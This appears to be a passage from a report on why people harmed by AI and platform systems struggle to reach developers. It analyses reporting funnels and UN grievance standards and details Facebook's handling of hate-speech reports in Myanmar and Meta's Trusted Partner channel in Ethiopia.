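# When the people harmed by AI cannot reach its developers

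## How developers learn of harm, and why some people go unheard

Organisations that build AI systems learn how people use them mostly from automatic records. Servers log queries and clicks, and payment records show who subscribes and who cancels. These records rarely reveal harm. When a hiring program rejects a qualified applicant because of her age, the log entry looks the same as one for a fair rejection. The developer will usually find out only if someone notices what happened and reports it, and the report reaches a person who can change the program.

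Whether a developer learns of harm depends largely on the harmed person's relationship to the system. A *developer* builds a system and can change it. A *deployer* uses it on people, as a bank or a welfare agency might. A *user* operates it, and *affected people* are those it has effects on, whether or not they use it. One person or company can hold several of these roles. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice is both a user and an affected person, and a company that writes its own hiring software is both developer and deployer. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes how the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, lists the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the harmed parties in separate fields. Affected people who aren't users, such as a job applicant screened by another firm's software, are in the weakest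 position. The applicant has never opened the program, has no account with its developer and may never have heard of the firm.

### The routes by which harm becomes known

A *feedback channel* is any route by which news of harm can reach someone able to change the system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of automatic channels: classifiers screen a system's inputs and outputs while it runs, slower classifiers re-examine flagged exchanges, and other monitors periodically check stored logs. But the paper also cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. That figure concerns the running of a service, which engineers watch closely. Sidhu and colleagues think that harms spread thinly over many people may be detected only through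 reports from those affected.

Report buttons and customer-support desks mostly serve people who already use or pay for the product. Users can also alert developers informally. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) recounts how OpenAI noticed a problem with ChatGPT's personality when enough users posted about it online. That required a great many people to encounter the same fault at once and care enough to post about it.

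Developers also test their systems before release, and testers find the failures they thought to look for. Otherwise, developers learn of harm from outsiders. Journalists publish stories, regulators investigate, and civil-society groups pass on warnings, as they did to Facebook about Myanmar, where the company was slow to act. People harmed by somebody else's use of a system can also sue. According to CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), an interview with the researcher Caio Machado, OpenAI faces 38 lawsuits accusing it of failing to warn police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Such lawsuits get a company's attention, but only after the harm, and only for plaintiffs who can find a lawyer.

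### What a report has to survive

Sociologists of law have studied a similar problem. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path from an injury to a dispute into stages. In *naming*, a person recognizes that an experience has injured her. In *blaming*, she holds someone responsible. In *claiming*, she asks that party for a remedy. Few injuries reach claiming, and most of the others are dropped early, before a court or complaints office could learn of them. Social position, as well as personality, affects who gives up. A report of AI harm passes through much the same stages but faces some additional practical obstacles.

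People must notice a harm before they can report it. Felstiner and colleagues give the example of shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and long took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only when they stopped taking this for granted. Someone whom an algorithm has wrongly scored as a bad credit risk sees an ordinary refusal, and would have to know how the system treated other people to suspect a problem. Slow harms are even harder to notice. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence or subtle persuasion rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. All of those incidents were recorded through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none includes a child's own account.

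A person who has been harmed must then trace the harm to a system. Masaar's *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (2026) describes the case of iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a lawsuit by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The commission alleged that the company's hiring software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The case involved more than 200 qualified applicants. A rejected applicant often cannot tell whether anyone read her application. Even if she suspects discrimination, the organisation that designed or bought the tool holds the evidence. She also cannot easily tell whether the fault lay in the tool's design, a client's use of it or a supplier's work, so she may well complain to a party that cannot fix it.

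The next obstacle is finding where to report a harm. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on how people report flaws in general-purpose AI systems, even experienced AI researchers have difficulty working out where to send a report. Developers often keep two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) describes the complaint systems available to the general public as often hard to find, cumbersome and slow to respond.

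People who find a channel for reporting harm may still be unable to use it. The form may be only in English. A woman reporting a fake nude of herself may have to give her name and send the image to strangers. A benefits claimant who objects to an agency's scoring system complains to the same office that decides her payments.

Once a person has reported a harm, someone at the developer has to read and understand the report, then either act on it or quickly *escalate* it, meaning pass it to someone with the authority to act. The developer also has to reply. Felstiner and colleagues count a delay as a rejection when the claimant takes it for resistance, and people who never got an answer to one report have little reason to write another.

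### Two groups with the same harms

In this invented example, two groups each suffer 1,000 harms from the same system. Group A are paying customers who write in the developer's language. Group B live in a country where the developer has no staff, and a deployer uses the system to score them. Each probability below is the share of harms that pass a step, out of those that passed the previous step.

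| Step | Group A: probability | Group A: harms remaining | Group B: probability | Group B: harms remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person notices the harm | 0.8 | 800 | 0.4 | 400 |
| Traces it to the system | 0.5 | 400 | 0.1 | 40 |
| Finds a channel | 0.5 | 200 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Can use it safely and in their language | 0.5 | 100 | 0.1 | 2 |

The developer receives 100 reports from Group A and 2 from Group B. The *reporting rate*, meaning the share of harms in a group that lead to a report the developer receives, is 10% for A and 0.2% for B. The groups differ by at most a factor of five at any one step, but the factors multiply to a fiftyfold gap (2 × 5 × 1 × 5). It would take 50,000 harms in Group B to produce as many reports as 1,000 harms produce in Group A. If each harm leads to a report independently of the others, there is about a one in seven chance (0.998 to the power of 1,000)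 that the developer receives no reports from 1,000 harms in Group B.

Suppose that the developer now translates the form and lets people report anonymously, which raises Group B's last probability from 0.1 to 0.5. Reports from Group B rise to 10, still a tenth of Group A's, because most people in Group B never learned that a system was involved. Felstiner and colleagues criticized efforts to widen access to the courts for the same reason. Such efforts help people who have already turned an injury into a dispute, and may add to the advantage those people had.

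### Why few reports need not mean little harm

A count of reports has several causes. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three of them: how readily people observe and report incidents, how widely the system is used, and how often a given amount of use does harm. A low count may come from any of these, so a developer who judged by the reports it received would wrongly conclude that 98% of the harm falls on Group A and assign its engineers there. The paper lists treating missing data as absence of harm among the main problems with raw incident counts.

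Public incident databases have the same problem. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel like the one above, in which someone must detect a harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it before it can enter a database, and the biases at each stage multiply. They expect dramatic harms to well-resourced English speakers to be likely to get through. Their contrasting example is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where people do not speak English. No claimant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender replaces the system before anyone has identified the pattern. Anyone can submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, but *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that four named individuals had submitted half of them. The database's contents therefore depend a good deal on what a few people happen to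 read.

Real reporting rates are hard to measure because nobody has a list of the harms that went unreported. Consumer fraud is an exception, because law-enforcement cases sometimes produce a list of victims. Raval (2020), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, compared such victims with people who had complained and found much lower complaint rates in areas with large minority populations. Consumer Action's *New report* (2018) quotes figures from an earlier version of the study, in which residents of heavily Black areas were 44% less likely to complain, relative to their rate of victimisation, and residents of heavily Hispanic areas were 36% less likely. These gaps are far smaller than the fiftyfold gap in the invented example, but they arose within one country, among people who had bought something and could name the seller.

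Whether people complain also depends on the kind of harm. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* reports that 4.8% of victims complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body in North America that takes consumer complaints. The share was around 20% among victims of debt-relief fraud and under 1% among buyers of fraudulent weight-loss products. An agency that ranked frauds by complaints would badly underrate weight-loss fraud.

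Without a list of victims, repeat reports can sometimes serve instead. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied residents' reports to city agencies about problems such as damaged street trees. The first report proves that the problem exists. The speed at which further reports of the same problem come in then gives an estimate of how readily people in that area report. In the simplest version, the reporting rate per day (a measure of speed, unlike the share defined above) is

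λ = (number of repeat reports) ÷ (days of observation after the first report),

with both quantities summed over many similar incidents. Three repeat reports in 30 days give a λ of 0.1, and an expected wait of 1/λ, or ten days, between the start of a problem and its first report. Applied to New York, the method showed that residents of downtown Manhattan report similar problems at three times the rate of residents of Queens. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023), which used a different model on reports of flooding in New York, put the average reporting rate for white residents 24% above that for Black residents.

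This may apply only partly to AI, because many people walk past a fallen tree, but a wrongly refused loan may be seen only by the applicant, who does not know the refusal was wrong. Analysts can use statistical tests to look for patterns across individual complaints about a system, but these tests also rely on the complaints people have managed to send.

### Exit and voice

Even a report that reaches a company competes for attention with everything else the company hears. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation serves them badly. They can leave (*exit*) or stay and complain (*voice*). Exit shows up in the revenue figures even if the people leaving don't explain why. Voice takes more effort but gives managers more information, and they have reason to listen partly because the person complaining might otherwise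 leave.

People who are not customers cannot put pressure on a developer by taking their business elsewhere. A job applicant rejected by screening software, for example, has no subscription to cancel, and the software company loses nothing if she stops applying for jobs. Her complaints also carry little weight, because ignoring them loses the company no sales and its support desk is for customers. The employer that bought the software can complain or switch products, but it may be content with a program that rejects applicants quickly and cheaply. The applicant therefore has to rely on a reporter, a regulator, a lawyer or a campaigning organisation to speak for her.

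### A standard for complaint procedures

Human-rights standards for business start with the people affected, whether or not they are customers. Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that public discussion of AI risk instead locates risk in the models, leaves laboratories and their technical experts to manage it, and marginalizes questions of accountability and rights.

The main international text is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Under Principle 29, companies should set up or take part in *grievance mechanisms*, procedures through which individuals and communities whom the business may harm can complain and seek a remedy. People can complain without alleging a human-rights abuse. The mechanism is meant to put individual harms right early and to help the company find faults in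 its own practices from patterns in the complaints.

Principle 31 says what makes a mechanism effective. It should be:

- Legitimate: the people it serves trust it, and someone answers for the fair handling of complaints.
- Accessible: all those people know about it, and those who face barriers get help.
- Predictable: it has a known procedure, a rough time for each stage and a clear range of outcomes.
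- Equitable: complainants can get the information, advice and expertise they need to take part on fair terms.
- Transparent: complainants hear how their case is going, and outsiders can learn how well the mechanism performs.
- Rights-compatible: outcomes and remedies agree with internationally recognised human rights.
- A source of continuous learning: whoever runs it uses past complaints to improve it and to prevent further harm.
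- Based on engagement and dialogue: the company consults the people it serves about the design and seeks agreed solutions.

The last criterion applies only to mechanisms that companies help to run. Its commentary says a company cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide the outcome alone, so any ruling should come from an independent third party. The commentary on accessibility lists the barriers a mechanism may have to overcome: lack of awareness, language, literacy, cost, location and fear of reprisal.

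The Principles create no new obligations in international law, so a company does not break any rule just by ignoring them. A later United Nations report on access to remedy noted that they set criteria for the mechanisms without explaining what counts as an effective remedy. A company could therefore publish its procedure, meet its deadlines and still give complainants very little. The criteria also apply mainly to the later steps of reporting harm. They cover whether people know of the mechanism, but are less useful to someone who does not know that a system made the decision about her.

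## Myanmar: Facebook and the reports it was slow to act on

In Myanmar, the people who saw harm coming knew which company to tell. Hate speech against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in the west of the country, spread on Facebook for years, and local organisations repeatedly complained to the company. By August 2017, so many people in Myanmar used Facebook that BuzzFeed called it virtually synonymous with the internet. That month, Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of massacres, rape and arson that forced more than 700,000 Rohingya to flee to Bangladesh, according to Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar Critical Hearings in Rohingya Genocide Case* (2026).

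Facebook, whose parent company took the name Meta in 2021, wrote the software that ranked posts and the rules for removing them, and could change both. It relied heavily on users to report hate speech before its moderators reviewed it.

### Early warnings and few reviewers

Reuters traced the early warnings in an August 2018 investigation. In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian documentary maker, met Elliot Schrage, then Facebook's head of communications and public policy, and told him about hate speech and fake pages in Myanmar. In July 2014 a false rumour on Facebook that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman set off riots in Mandalay in which two people died. In May 2015 David Madden, the founder of Phandeeyar, a technology centre in Yangon, warned in a talk at Facebook's California headquarters that the platform could play the part in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan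 genocide.

Callan and Madden could speak to Facebook's staff face to face, but most people in Myanmar had only the report button. Few of the people handling their reports could read the posts. According to Reuters, two Burmese speakers were reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015. By mid-2018 a contractor in Kuala Lumpur employed about 60 reviewers for a country with some 18 million users, or one for every 300,000. Staff who spoke only English could not rely on Facebook's automatic translation, which Reuters found had turned a Burmese call to kill Muslims into a sentence about rainbows.

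Rohingya refugees who later sued Meta allege that users faced a further obstacle because the form for reporting a post was only in English, although people could post in Burmese. No court has tested that allegation. If it is true, the people best able to recognise dangerous Burmese posts would often have struggled to report them.

### The chain letters of September 2017

In early September 2017, while the army was driving Rohingya out of Rakhine, two chain messages spread across Myanmar through Messenger, Facebook's private messaging service. One went to Buddhists and the other to Muslims, and each urged its readers to take up arms against the other community. The messages caused widespread fear and at least three violent incidents, though no bloodshed.

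Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Vox in the spring of 2018 that Facebook's systems had detected messages meant to incite violence between Buddhists and Muslims, and that the company had stopped them. Six Myanmar civil society organizations (2018) replied in an open letter dated 5 April, "We believe your system, in this case, was us." They had found the messages themselves and emailed them to Facebook.

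The groups said the messages had been circulating widely for three days when they sent that email on Saturday 9 September. Zuckerberg heard about the messages more than four days after they began to spread. BuzzFeed reported that the groups had tried for days to get Facebook to deal with the problem. Part of the delay came before Facebook received any report, because Messenger in Myanmar had no report function. Many recipients did not know the sender and might well have reported the message if they could. Instead, the warning reached Facebook because one of the activists spoke confident English and had a contact there.

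One of the groups' four criticisms was that Facebook relied too much on outsiders to find dangerous content. Someone had deliberately sent the same messages to large numbers of strangers, and the company had apparently not noticed the pattern despite all its data.

The groups also said that Facebook had no proper way to escalate an emergency. Its reporting tools did not let anyone mark a report as urgent, and as far as they knew, no Burmese-speaking employee took such reports directly from monitors in Myanmar. Reporting through a personal contact at Facebook can work very well for people who have one, but it stops working when the contact is asleep or changes jobs, and it does not help people who have never met anyone at the company.

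The third complaint was that Facebook would not work with local groups on lasting solutions. The groups had regular contact with its policy staff and had formally briefed them, but never got to meet the product, engineering and data teams. They wanted engineers to find duplicates of a post once someone had identified it as hateful, and data staff to trace flagged messages to their source and identify repeat offenders. A report of one copy of a chain letter could then have helped Facebook find and remove the others.

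Finally, the groups complained of a lack of transparency. Seven months after the incident, Facebook had not told them what had happened or what it had changed. It had also not answered many of the points they raised at a further briefing in December 2017. The groups therefore could not tell whether Facebook would handle the next emergency any better.

### Those who could report and those who came under attack

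The groups behind the letter worked from Yangon, far from the burning villages in northern Rakhine. They had offices, English speakers and a name that Facebook's policy staff recognised, all of which many of the Rohingya lacked.

A report button is also of use to the person harmed only if she sees the post, and hate speech is often written for other people. The military's posts about the Rohingya addressed the Buddhist majority, and a villager who had never opened Facebook could lose her home to people who had read them. A Rohingya user who did see the posts would still have had to get through the reporting form, and by September 2017 hundreds of thousands of people who might have complained were fleeing.

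Organisations in Yangon could report to Facebook on behalf of the people harmed, but only what their own monitors saw. The chain letters were relatively easy to spot because they went to people all over the country. A rumour that stayed within a few towns in Rakhine could do as much damage there and never reach anyone with a contact at Facebook.

Facebook's standard reporting tool failed even for UN investigators. Members of the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Myanmar found a Facebook post attacking a human-rights defender for supposedly cooperating with them. They reported it four times through the tool, and each time Facebook replied that the post broke none of its rules. The company removed the post only after the investigators contacted it through an official email address, and by then other users had copied it. The mission's 2018 report described Facebook's response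 to hate speech as slow and ineffective, though improved in the preceding months.

### Admission and reforms

Zuckerberg replied to the six groups by email within days. He apologised for not making clear how important they had been in the September case, and promised dozens more Burmese-speaking reviewers and an easier way to report Messenger conversations. The groups answered that this was nowhere near enough to give users in Myanmar the same care as users in the United States or Europe.

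Facebook made larger changes that year. On 27 August 2018, the day the UN mission published its main findings, it removed 18 accounts and 52 pages, which together had almost 12 million followers. It also banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. The massacres had begun a year earlier. In November Facebook published an assessment it had commissioned from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights. It conceded that before 2018 it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. By then it had 99 native speakers reviewing content from Myanmar. Meta also eventually gave selected local organisations, its Trusted Partners, a priority route for reporting dangerous content.

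*Proactive moderation*, in which software finds and removes content before anyone complains, was probably the most useful reform for people who cannot report. Facebook said that its own systems had flagged 63% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. These percentages cover only posts that Facebook acted on, so they don't measure how much hate speech both users and software missed.

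### A test of the reporting tools in 2025 and 2026

Many organisations that monitored Facebook in Myanmar closed or lost their funding after the military coup of February 2021. Human Rights Myanmar still does this work and has tested how well Facebook's tools perform. For its report *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), researchers searched for hate speech from August 2025 to July 2026 and collected 232 Facebook posts. They counted only "actionable" posts, meaning those that international human-rights law allows or requires states to restrict. To identify these, they used the United Nations' Rabat Plan of Action test, which considers the political context, the speaker's position and intent, and the post's content, reach and likelihood of causing harm.

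More than half the posts targeted the Rohingya. Explicit calls for imminent violence were extremely rare. Most posts mocked a group's identity, used slurs or accused a whole community of crimes. These posts are hard to detect with software that looks for threats, because their danger depends on what readers in Myanmar already believe about the people they target.

The researchers first waited a month to see which posts would disappear without their reporting them. They then used several ordinary accounts inside Myanmar, with no visible link to the organisation, to report the rest as hateful speech, and they appealed every rejection. The numbers in the appeals row come from the percentages the organisation published.

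| Stage | Posts at this stage | Gone or removed | Rejected | No decision | Of the 232, still online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month without action by the researchers | 232 | 132 | – | – | 100 |
| Ordinary report | 100 | 3 | 89 | 8 | 97 |
| Appeal | 89 | 13 | 68 | 8 | 84 |

At the end, 84 posts, or 36% of the original sample, were still online. The researchers had submitted 189 reports and appeals to get 16 posts taken down or restricted. About 15% of appeals succeeded, compared with about 3% of first reports. Facebook acted on 13 of the 16 posts only on appeal, after rejecting the first report.

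Facebook was also slow to decide, taking a median of four days on a report and another six and a half on an appeal. People could keep reading and sharing the post during that time.

Most rejections of reports arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after submission, and most rejections of appeals after exactly 156 hours. Responses to successful reports and appeals arrived at varying times. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that Facebook may close some reports automatically at a deadline, without anyone assessing them, to keep the backlog down. It concedes that it cannot show this, and that batch processing or internal targets could produce the same pattern. Reviewers might also decide earlier and the system send out rejections on a schedule. But it is hard to see why human reviewers working through a queue would finish so many cases after exactly the same number of hours. Facebook could settle the question,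 and come closer to meeting the UN's Principle 31, by explaining how it closes reports.

The test's sample does not represent all hate speech in Myanmar, because the researchers found the posts through keyword searches, Facebook's recommendations and tips from other organisations. They also could not tell why the first 132 posts disappeared. Facebook's software may have removed them, other users may have reported them, or the people who posted them may have deleted them, so 132 is the most that Facebook could have removed in that month.

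The 3% success rate does not apply to reports of new posts, which might succeed more often. Facebook's systems have already missed or cleared a post that has been up for a month, and other users may have reported it before. The researchers also reported especially dangerous posts at once and left them out of the data, so the test does not show how Facebook handles the most urgent cases. The organisation itself judged which posts were actionable. Because Facebook's rules are in some respects broader than international law, most of these posts probably broke them, but a reviewer could have disagreed about some.

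The test had no comparison group, so it also cannot show that users in Myanmar get worse treatment than users elsewhere, or that Facebook is worse than its rivals. Telegram gave the researchers too little information about their reports for them to run the same test there.

### The change of policy in January 2025

Half a year before the test began, Zuckerberg announced a new approach to moderation under the slogan "more speech and fewer mistakes". Automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, and Facebook would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. The company had earlier argued that more automation helped it find harmful content, including in Myanmar, but it now argued that automated systems removed too many harmless posts. Such removals do real harm, and in a country where the army arrests people for what they write, a wrongly deleted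 post may be valuable testimony.

According to Human Rights Myanmar, Facebook's own figures show that removals for violence and incitement and for hateful conduct fell sharply worldwide between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. They also show the company relying much more on user reports. The organisation does not claim that the new policy caused what it found in Myanmar. It began monitoring after the change, so it has no earlier period for comparison, and Facebook publishes enforcement figures only for the whole world. Facebook now reports every six months instead of every quarter, and appears to have published only one independent assessment of its figures, in 2021.

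Still, the test results make the change worrying, because the policy relies more on user reports, and in Myanmar reports on month-old posts achieved almost nothing. Mistaken removals mostly hurt people who post, who get a notice and can appeal, but Facebook doesn't notify the people hurt when it misses hate speech about them.

Rohingya who have left Myanmar are also at risk. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) recounts how attackers threw petrol bombs at a Rohingya settlement in Johor, Malaysia, in October 2026. Two Facebook clips that appeared to show Rohingya youths insulting Malays had gone viral beforehand, and police believe they triggered the attack. One of the men depicted says someone misused his photograph to make the clips, which appeared during a months-long campaign of AI-generated videos.

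### Asking for a remedy

Rohingya refugees have asked Meta for compensation in more than one way. Youth groups in the camps in Bangladesh asked Facebook to fund a $1 million education project as a remedy. Amnesty International reported that the company refused in early 2021, saying it did not directly engage in philanthropy.

Later that year Rohingya plaintiffs sued in California, in a proposed class action for at least $150 billion. They argued that Facebook's design was defective because likes, shares and comments rewarded people for hateful posts, and the ranking algorithm then showed the posts that drew these reactions to more people. The judges illustrated the theory with two posts by the same user, a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. In their example, the false story gets more reactions, so Facebook shows it to more people, and the user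 learns to write more conspiracy stories and fewer recipes.

A district court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had missed a two-year deadline to sue. On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld the dismissal for a different reason (*Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, Nelson and Berzon, 2026). It relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides.

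The court applies Section 230 if a defendant runs an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher, and someone else provided the content. Both sides agreed that Facebook was an online service. The judges found that the claim treated Facebook as a publisher, following the court's earlier rulings that matching users with content counts as publishing, even when users did not ask for the content. They also found that Facebook had not helped create the posts, because its algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts like any others and was therefore legally a neutral tool.

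That neutrality was a large part of the plaintiffs' complaint. They said Facebook had used the same ranking system everywhere, including in a country with violent ethnic conflict and too few moderators who could read the posts. They did not accuse it of favouring hatred of the Rohingya. Under the court's precedents, a company that treats all content alike is protected even if the results differ greatly from country to country.

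The plaintiffs also argued that the law of Myanmar should apply, since it contains no such immunity. The judges replied that Myanmar's laws barely addressed the matter. The plaintiffs' own expert could not find any case there involving a social media company. People harmed in Myanmar therefore had little local law to use against a company that was protected by the law of its home country.

All three judges nonetheless thought their court had read Section 230 too broadly. Marsha Berzon, joined by William Fletcher, argued that a recommendation is the company's own message to the user rather than publishing, and she urged the full court to reconsider. Ryan Nelson considered this the wrong case for correcting the error, because he took Facebook's 2009 algorithm to be a primitive one that did not adapt to individual users. Berzon pointed out that the complaint did allege recommendations based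 on users' interests. Nelson also doubted that Facebook counts as a "product" under product liability law, so the plaintiffs might have lost even without Section 230.

In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, the law professor Goldman says he thinks the judges misunderstand publishing. A publisher decides what to promote as well as what to print, and he argues that an immunity that excluded such choices would protect little more than file storage. He also notes that the appeals court never ruled on the time limit. Even if Section 230 were repealed, the case would remain dismissed because it was filed too late.

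One of the Rohingya plaintiffs' arguments concerned Facebook's English-only reporting form. It may have been their best answer to Section 230. In a 2025 case against Twitter, the same court had held that a company can face a claim over inadequate reporting tools, because improving them need not require it to monitor what users post. But the Rohingya plaintiffs' lawyers mentioned the form only once in their opening brief and did not defend the argument in their reply, so the judges held that they had forfeited it.

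Another plaintiff got further in November, in the Ninth Circuit's *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026). She was suing over sex trafficking on Instagram and alleged that Meta had provided neither an adequate way to report trafficking nor a tool that would bring an immediate response. The court ruled that Section 230 did not bar this claim but did bar her claims about age checks, recommendations and missing warnings. The decision sets no precedent, and a lower court must still decide whether California law recognises such a claim. For now, people harmed through a platform may have a better chance in this court if they sue over an inadequate reporting tool than over the platform's recommendations.

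Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reported that the Rohingya plaintiffs had asked the full court to rehear their case and that Meta opposed the request. On 3 November the judges in the Instagram case still cited the April ruling, with no sign that the full court had agreed to rehear the Rohingya case.

### The judgment in The Hague

On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in northern Rakhine. The Gambia had brought the case. The court had never before found a state responsible for genocide. Myanmar had defended its operations there as counter-terrorism, and its presidential spokeswoman called the ruling unfair, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026).

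*The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026) describes how the ICJ judges examined as evidence a network of 43 Facebook pages that the military ran or had links to. The commander-in-chief's office alone had about 2.9 million followers. Between July and December 2017, 36 of the pages carried more than 10,000 items of hate speech, which called the Rohingya animals and a threat to Buddhism.

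Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and governments rarely write that intent down. The judges therefore looked at the circumstances and counted the military's hate campaign, on Facebook and elsewhere, as one sign of intent. They found that the campaign and a history of discriminatory laws had created an atmosphere conducive to the violence.

The Gambia also argued that the posts were direct and public incitement to genocide, which is a crime under the Genocide Convention. The court rejected this by fourteen votes to one. It accepted that the posts encouraged hatred and violence, but was not satisfied that the people who wrote them specifically intended to destroy the Rohingya or had directly called for genocide. The posts could still help prove the state's intent without meeting the legal definition of incitement. A moderation rule against explicit calls to genocide would therefore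 have missed much of the campaign.

The court had no jurisdiction over Meta and made no finding on the company's conduct. After nine years, that court has held Myanmar responsible, and another, which could judge Facebook, has found that the law protected the company.

### How much Facebook contributed

The evidence that Myanmar's military used Facebook to spread hatred is very strong. There is also good evidence that Facebook neglected the problem, since it had early warnings and few reviewers, and later admitted it had done too little. It is much harder to show that Facebook's software made the hatred spread further, or that this led to more violence.

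In March 2018 the chairman of the UN fact-finding mission said that social media, and Facebook in particular, had played a "determining role" in Myanmar. The mission's final report was more careful. It described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate, and called for an independent and thorough examination of how far posts had led to real violence. BSR likewise wrote that the relationship between posts and offline harm was not fully understood.

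Amnesty went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), concluding that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that Meta owed them reparations. It relied partly on internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had leaked. One concerned a video of U Wirathu, a monk known for preaching against Muslims. More than 70% of its views came from Facebook suggesting it after another video. That is direct evidence of amplification in Myanmar, but it dates from 2020 and covers one video. Many of the other documents describe how Facebook's ranking worked in general.

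The general argument is still a good one. If a system favours posts that provoke reactions, and hateful posts provoke the most reactions in a particular country, the system will favour hateful posts there. Nobody outside Meta can say by how much. The 2.9 million people who followed the commander-in-chief's office might have seen many of its posts under any ranking. Human Rights Myanmar tried to measure amplification in its recent test but gave up after months because the data were too unreliable. It noticed that new accounts soon received recommendations for discriminatory content, but only after the researchers had searched for terms related to minorities.

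The link from posts to violence is weaker still. Soldiers carried out much of the killing in a planned operation, and would have had their orders without Facebook. The Rohingya had also faced discrimination for decades before Facebook arrived in 2011. Posts could more plausibly have affected whether civilians joined in, and whether the public supported the army or objected. The chain letters are the clearest case of messages leading to particular incidents, but people forwarded them in Messenger, where no ranking algorithm chose the audience, and the incidents ended without bloodshed.

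Facebook appears to have given the military an enormous audience and done little to interfere with how the military used it. Its ranking system probably showed hateful posts to more people, though how many more is unknown. Meta could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many views of the military's 43 pages in 2017 came from followers and how many came from Facebook's own recommendations.

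## Ethiopia: Facebook's priority channel for local organisations

In Myanmar, the warning about the chain letters reached Facebook because an activist had a contact there. Meta's Trusted Partner programme gives selected organisations a formal route to the company, separate from the report button that everyone else uses. The programme had been running since at least 2018 when war broke out in Ethiopia in November 2020.

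In the war, the federal government fought the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that ruled the northern region of Tigray, until a peace deal in November 2022. New Vision's *Heavy fighting, telecoms disruption as Ethiopia conflict rages* (2026) cites estimates of more than 600,000 dead. Experts told the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its content decisions, that Ethiopian media reported little from the areas of fighting, so people used Facebook to share and find news of the war (Gathimba, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, 2026). Nearly a year before the war, David Kaye, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, had urged social media companies to set up rapid channels for Ethiopian organisations to report worrying posts.

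### How the programme should work

Meta explained the programme in written answers to Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media and is a Trusted Partner. Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023) prints the answers in full. In February 2023 the programme included 465 organisations in 122 countries, from small local groups to international human-rights bodies.

Meta chooses the partners, looking for organisations that have monitored social media before, want to learn its content rules and represent the marginalised groups that harmful posts affect most. They must be independent of government control. They must also be non-profits, although Meta makes exceptions in countries that barely allow non-profits to register. Meta's staff check each candidate against company registers, press reports, lawsuits and sanctions lists. In 2022 Meta added a code of conduct and a trial period, with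 a review after three to six months.

An organisation admitted to the channel names the staff who may report, and they complete a remote induction. They can then report posts, accounts or wider campaigns by email or through a special function in the Facebook and Instagram apps. The email route accepts only addresses on an approved list, and Meta told Internews it could list no more than six. At the time of the review, messages from any other address did not get through, and the sender received no error message. A partner who wrote from the wrong account in an emergency could wait days for an answer to a report nobody had received. The app function requires staff to use their personal accounts, which many refused to do because they feared for their privacy and safety.

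Reports go to Meta's Global Escalations team, which works around the clock. Meta says it does not use automation to assess them. The team first ranks each report by urgency. Anything that might lead to imminent harm comes first, and the team considers whether the country is in a crisis or close to an election. If the post is not in English, the team brings in a native speaker. Specialists help with misinformation, and the staff who write Meta's content rules may join in on borderline cases. Meta then decides what to do and tells the partner.

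Meta says it expects partners to get an automatic receipt and, in general, a decision within one to five days, though complex cases may take longer. It does not promise to remove what partners report. But it relies heavily on them for one rule, under which it removes false claims and untraceable rumours that expert partners judge likely to contribute to imminent violence. Internews complains that Meta has never said how sure a partner has to be, or who decides when Meta disagrees.

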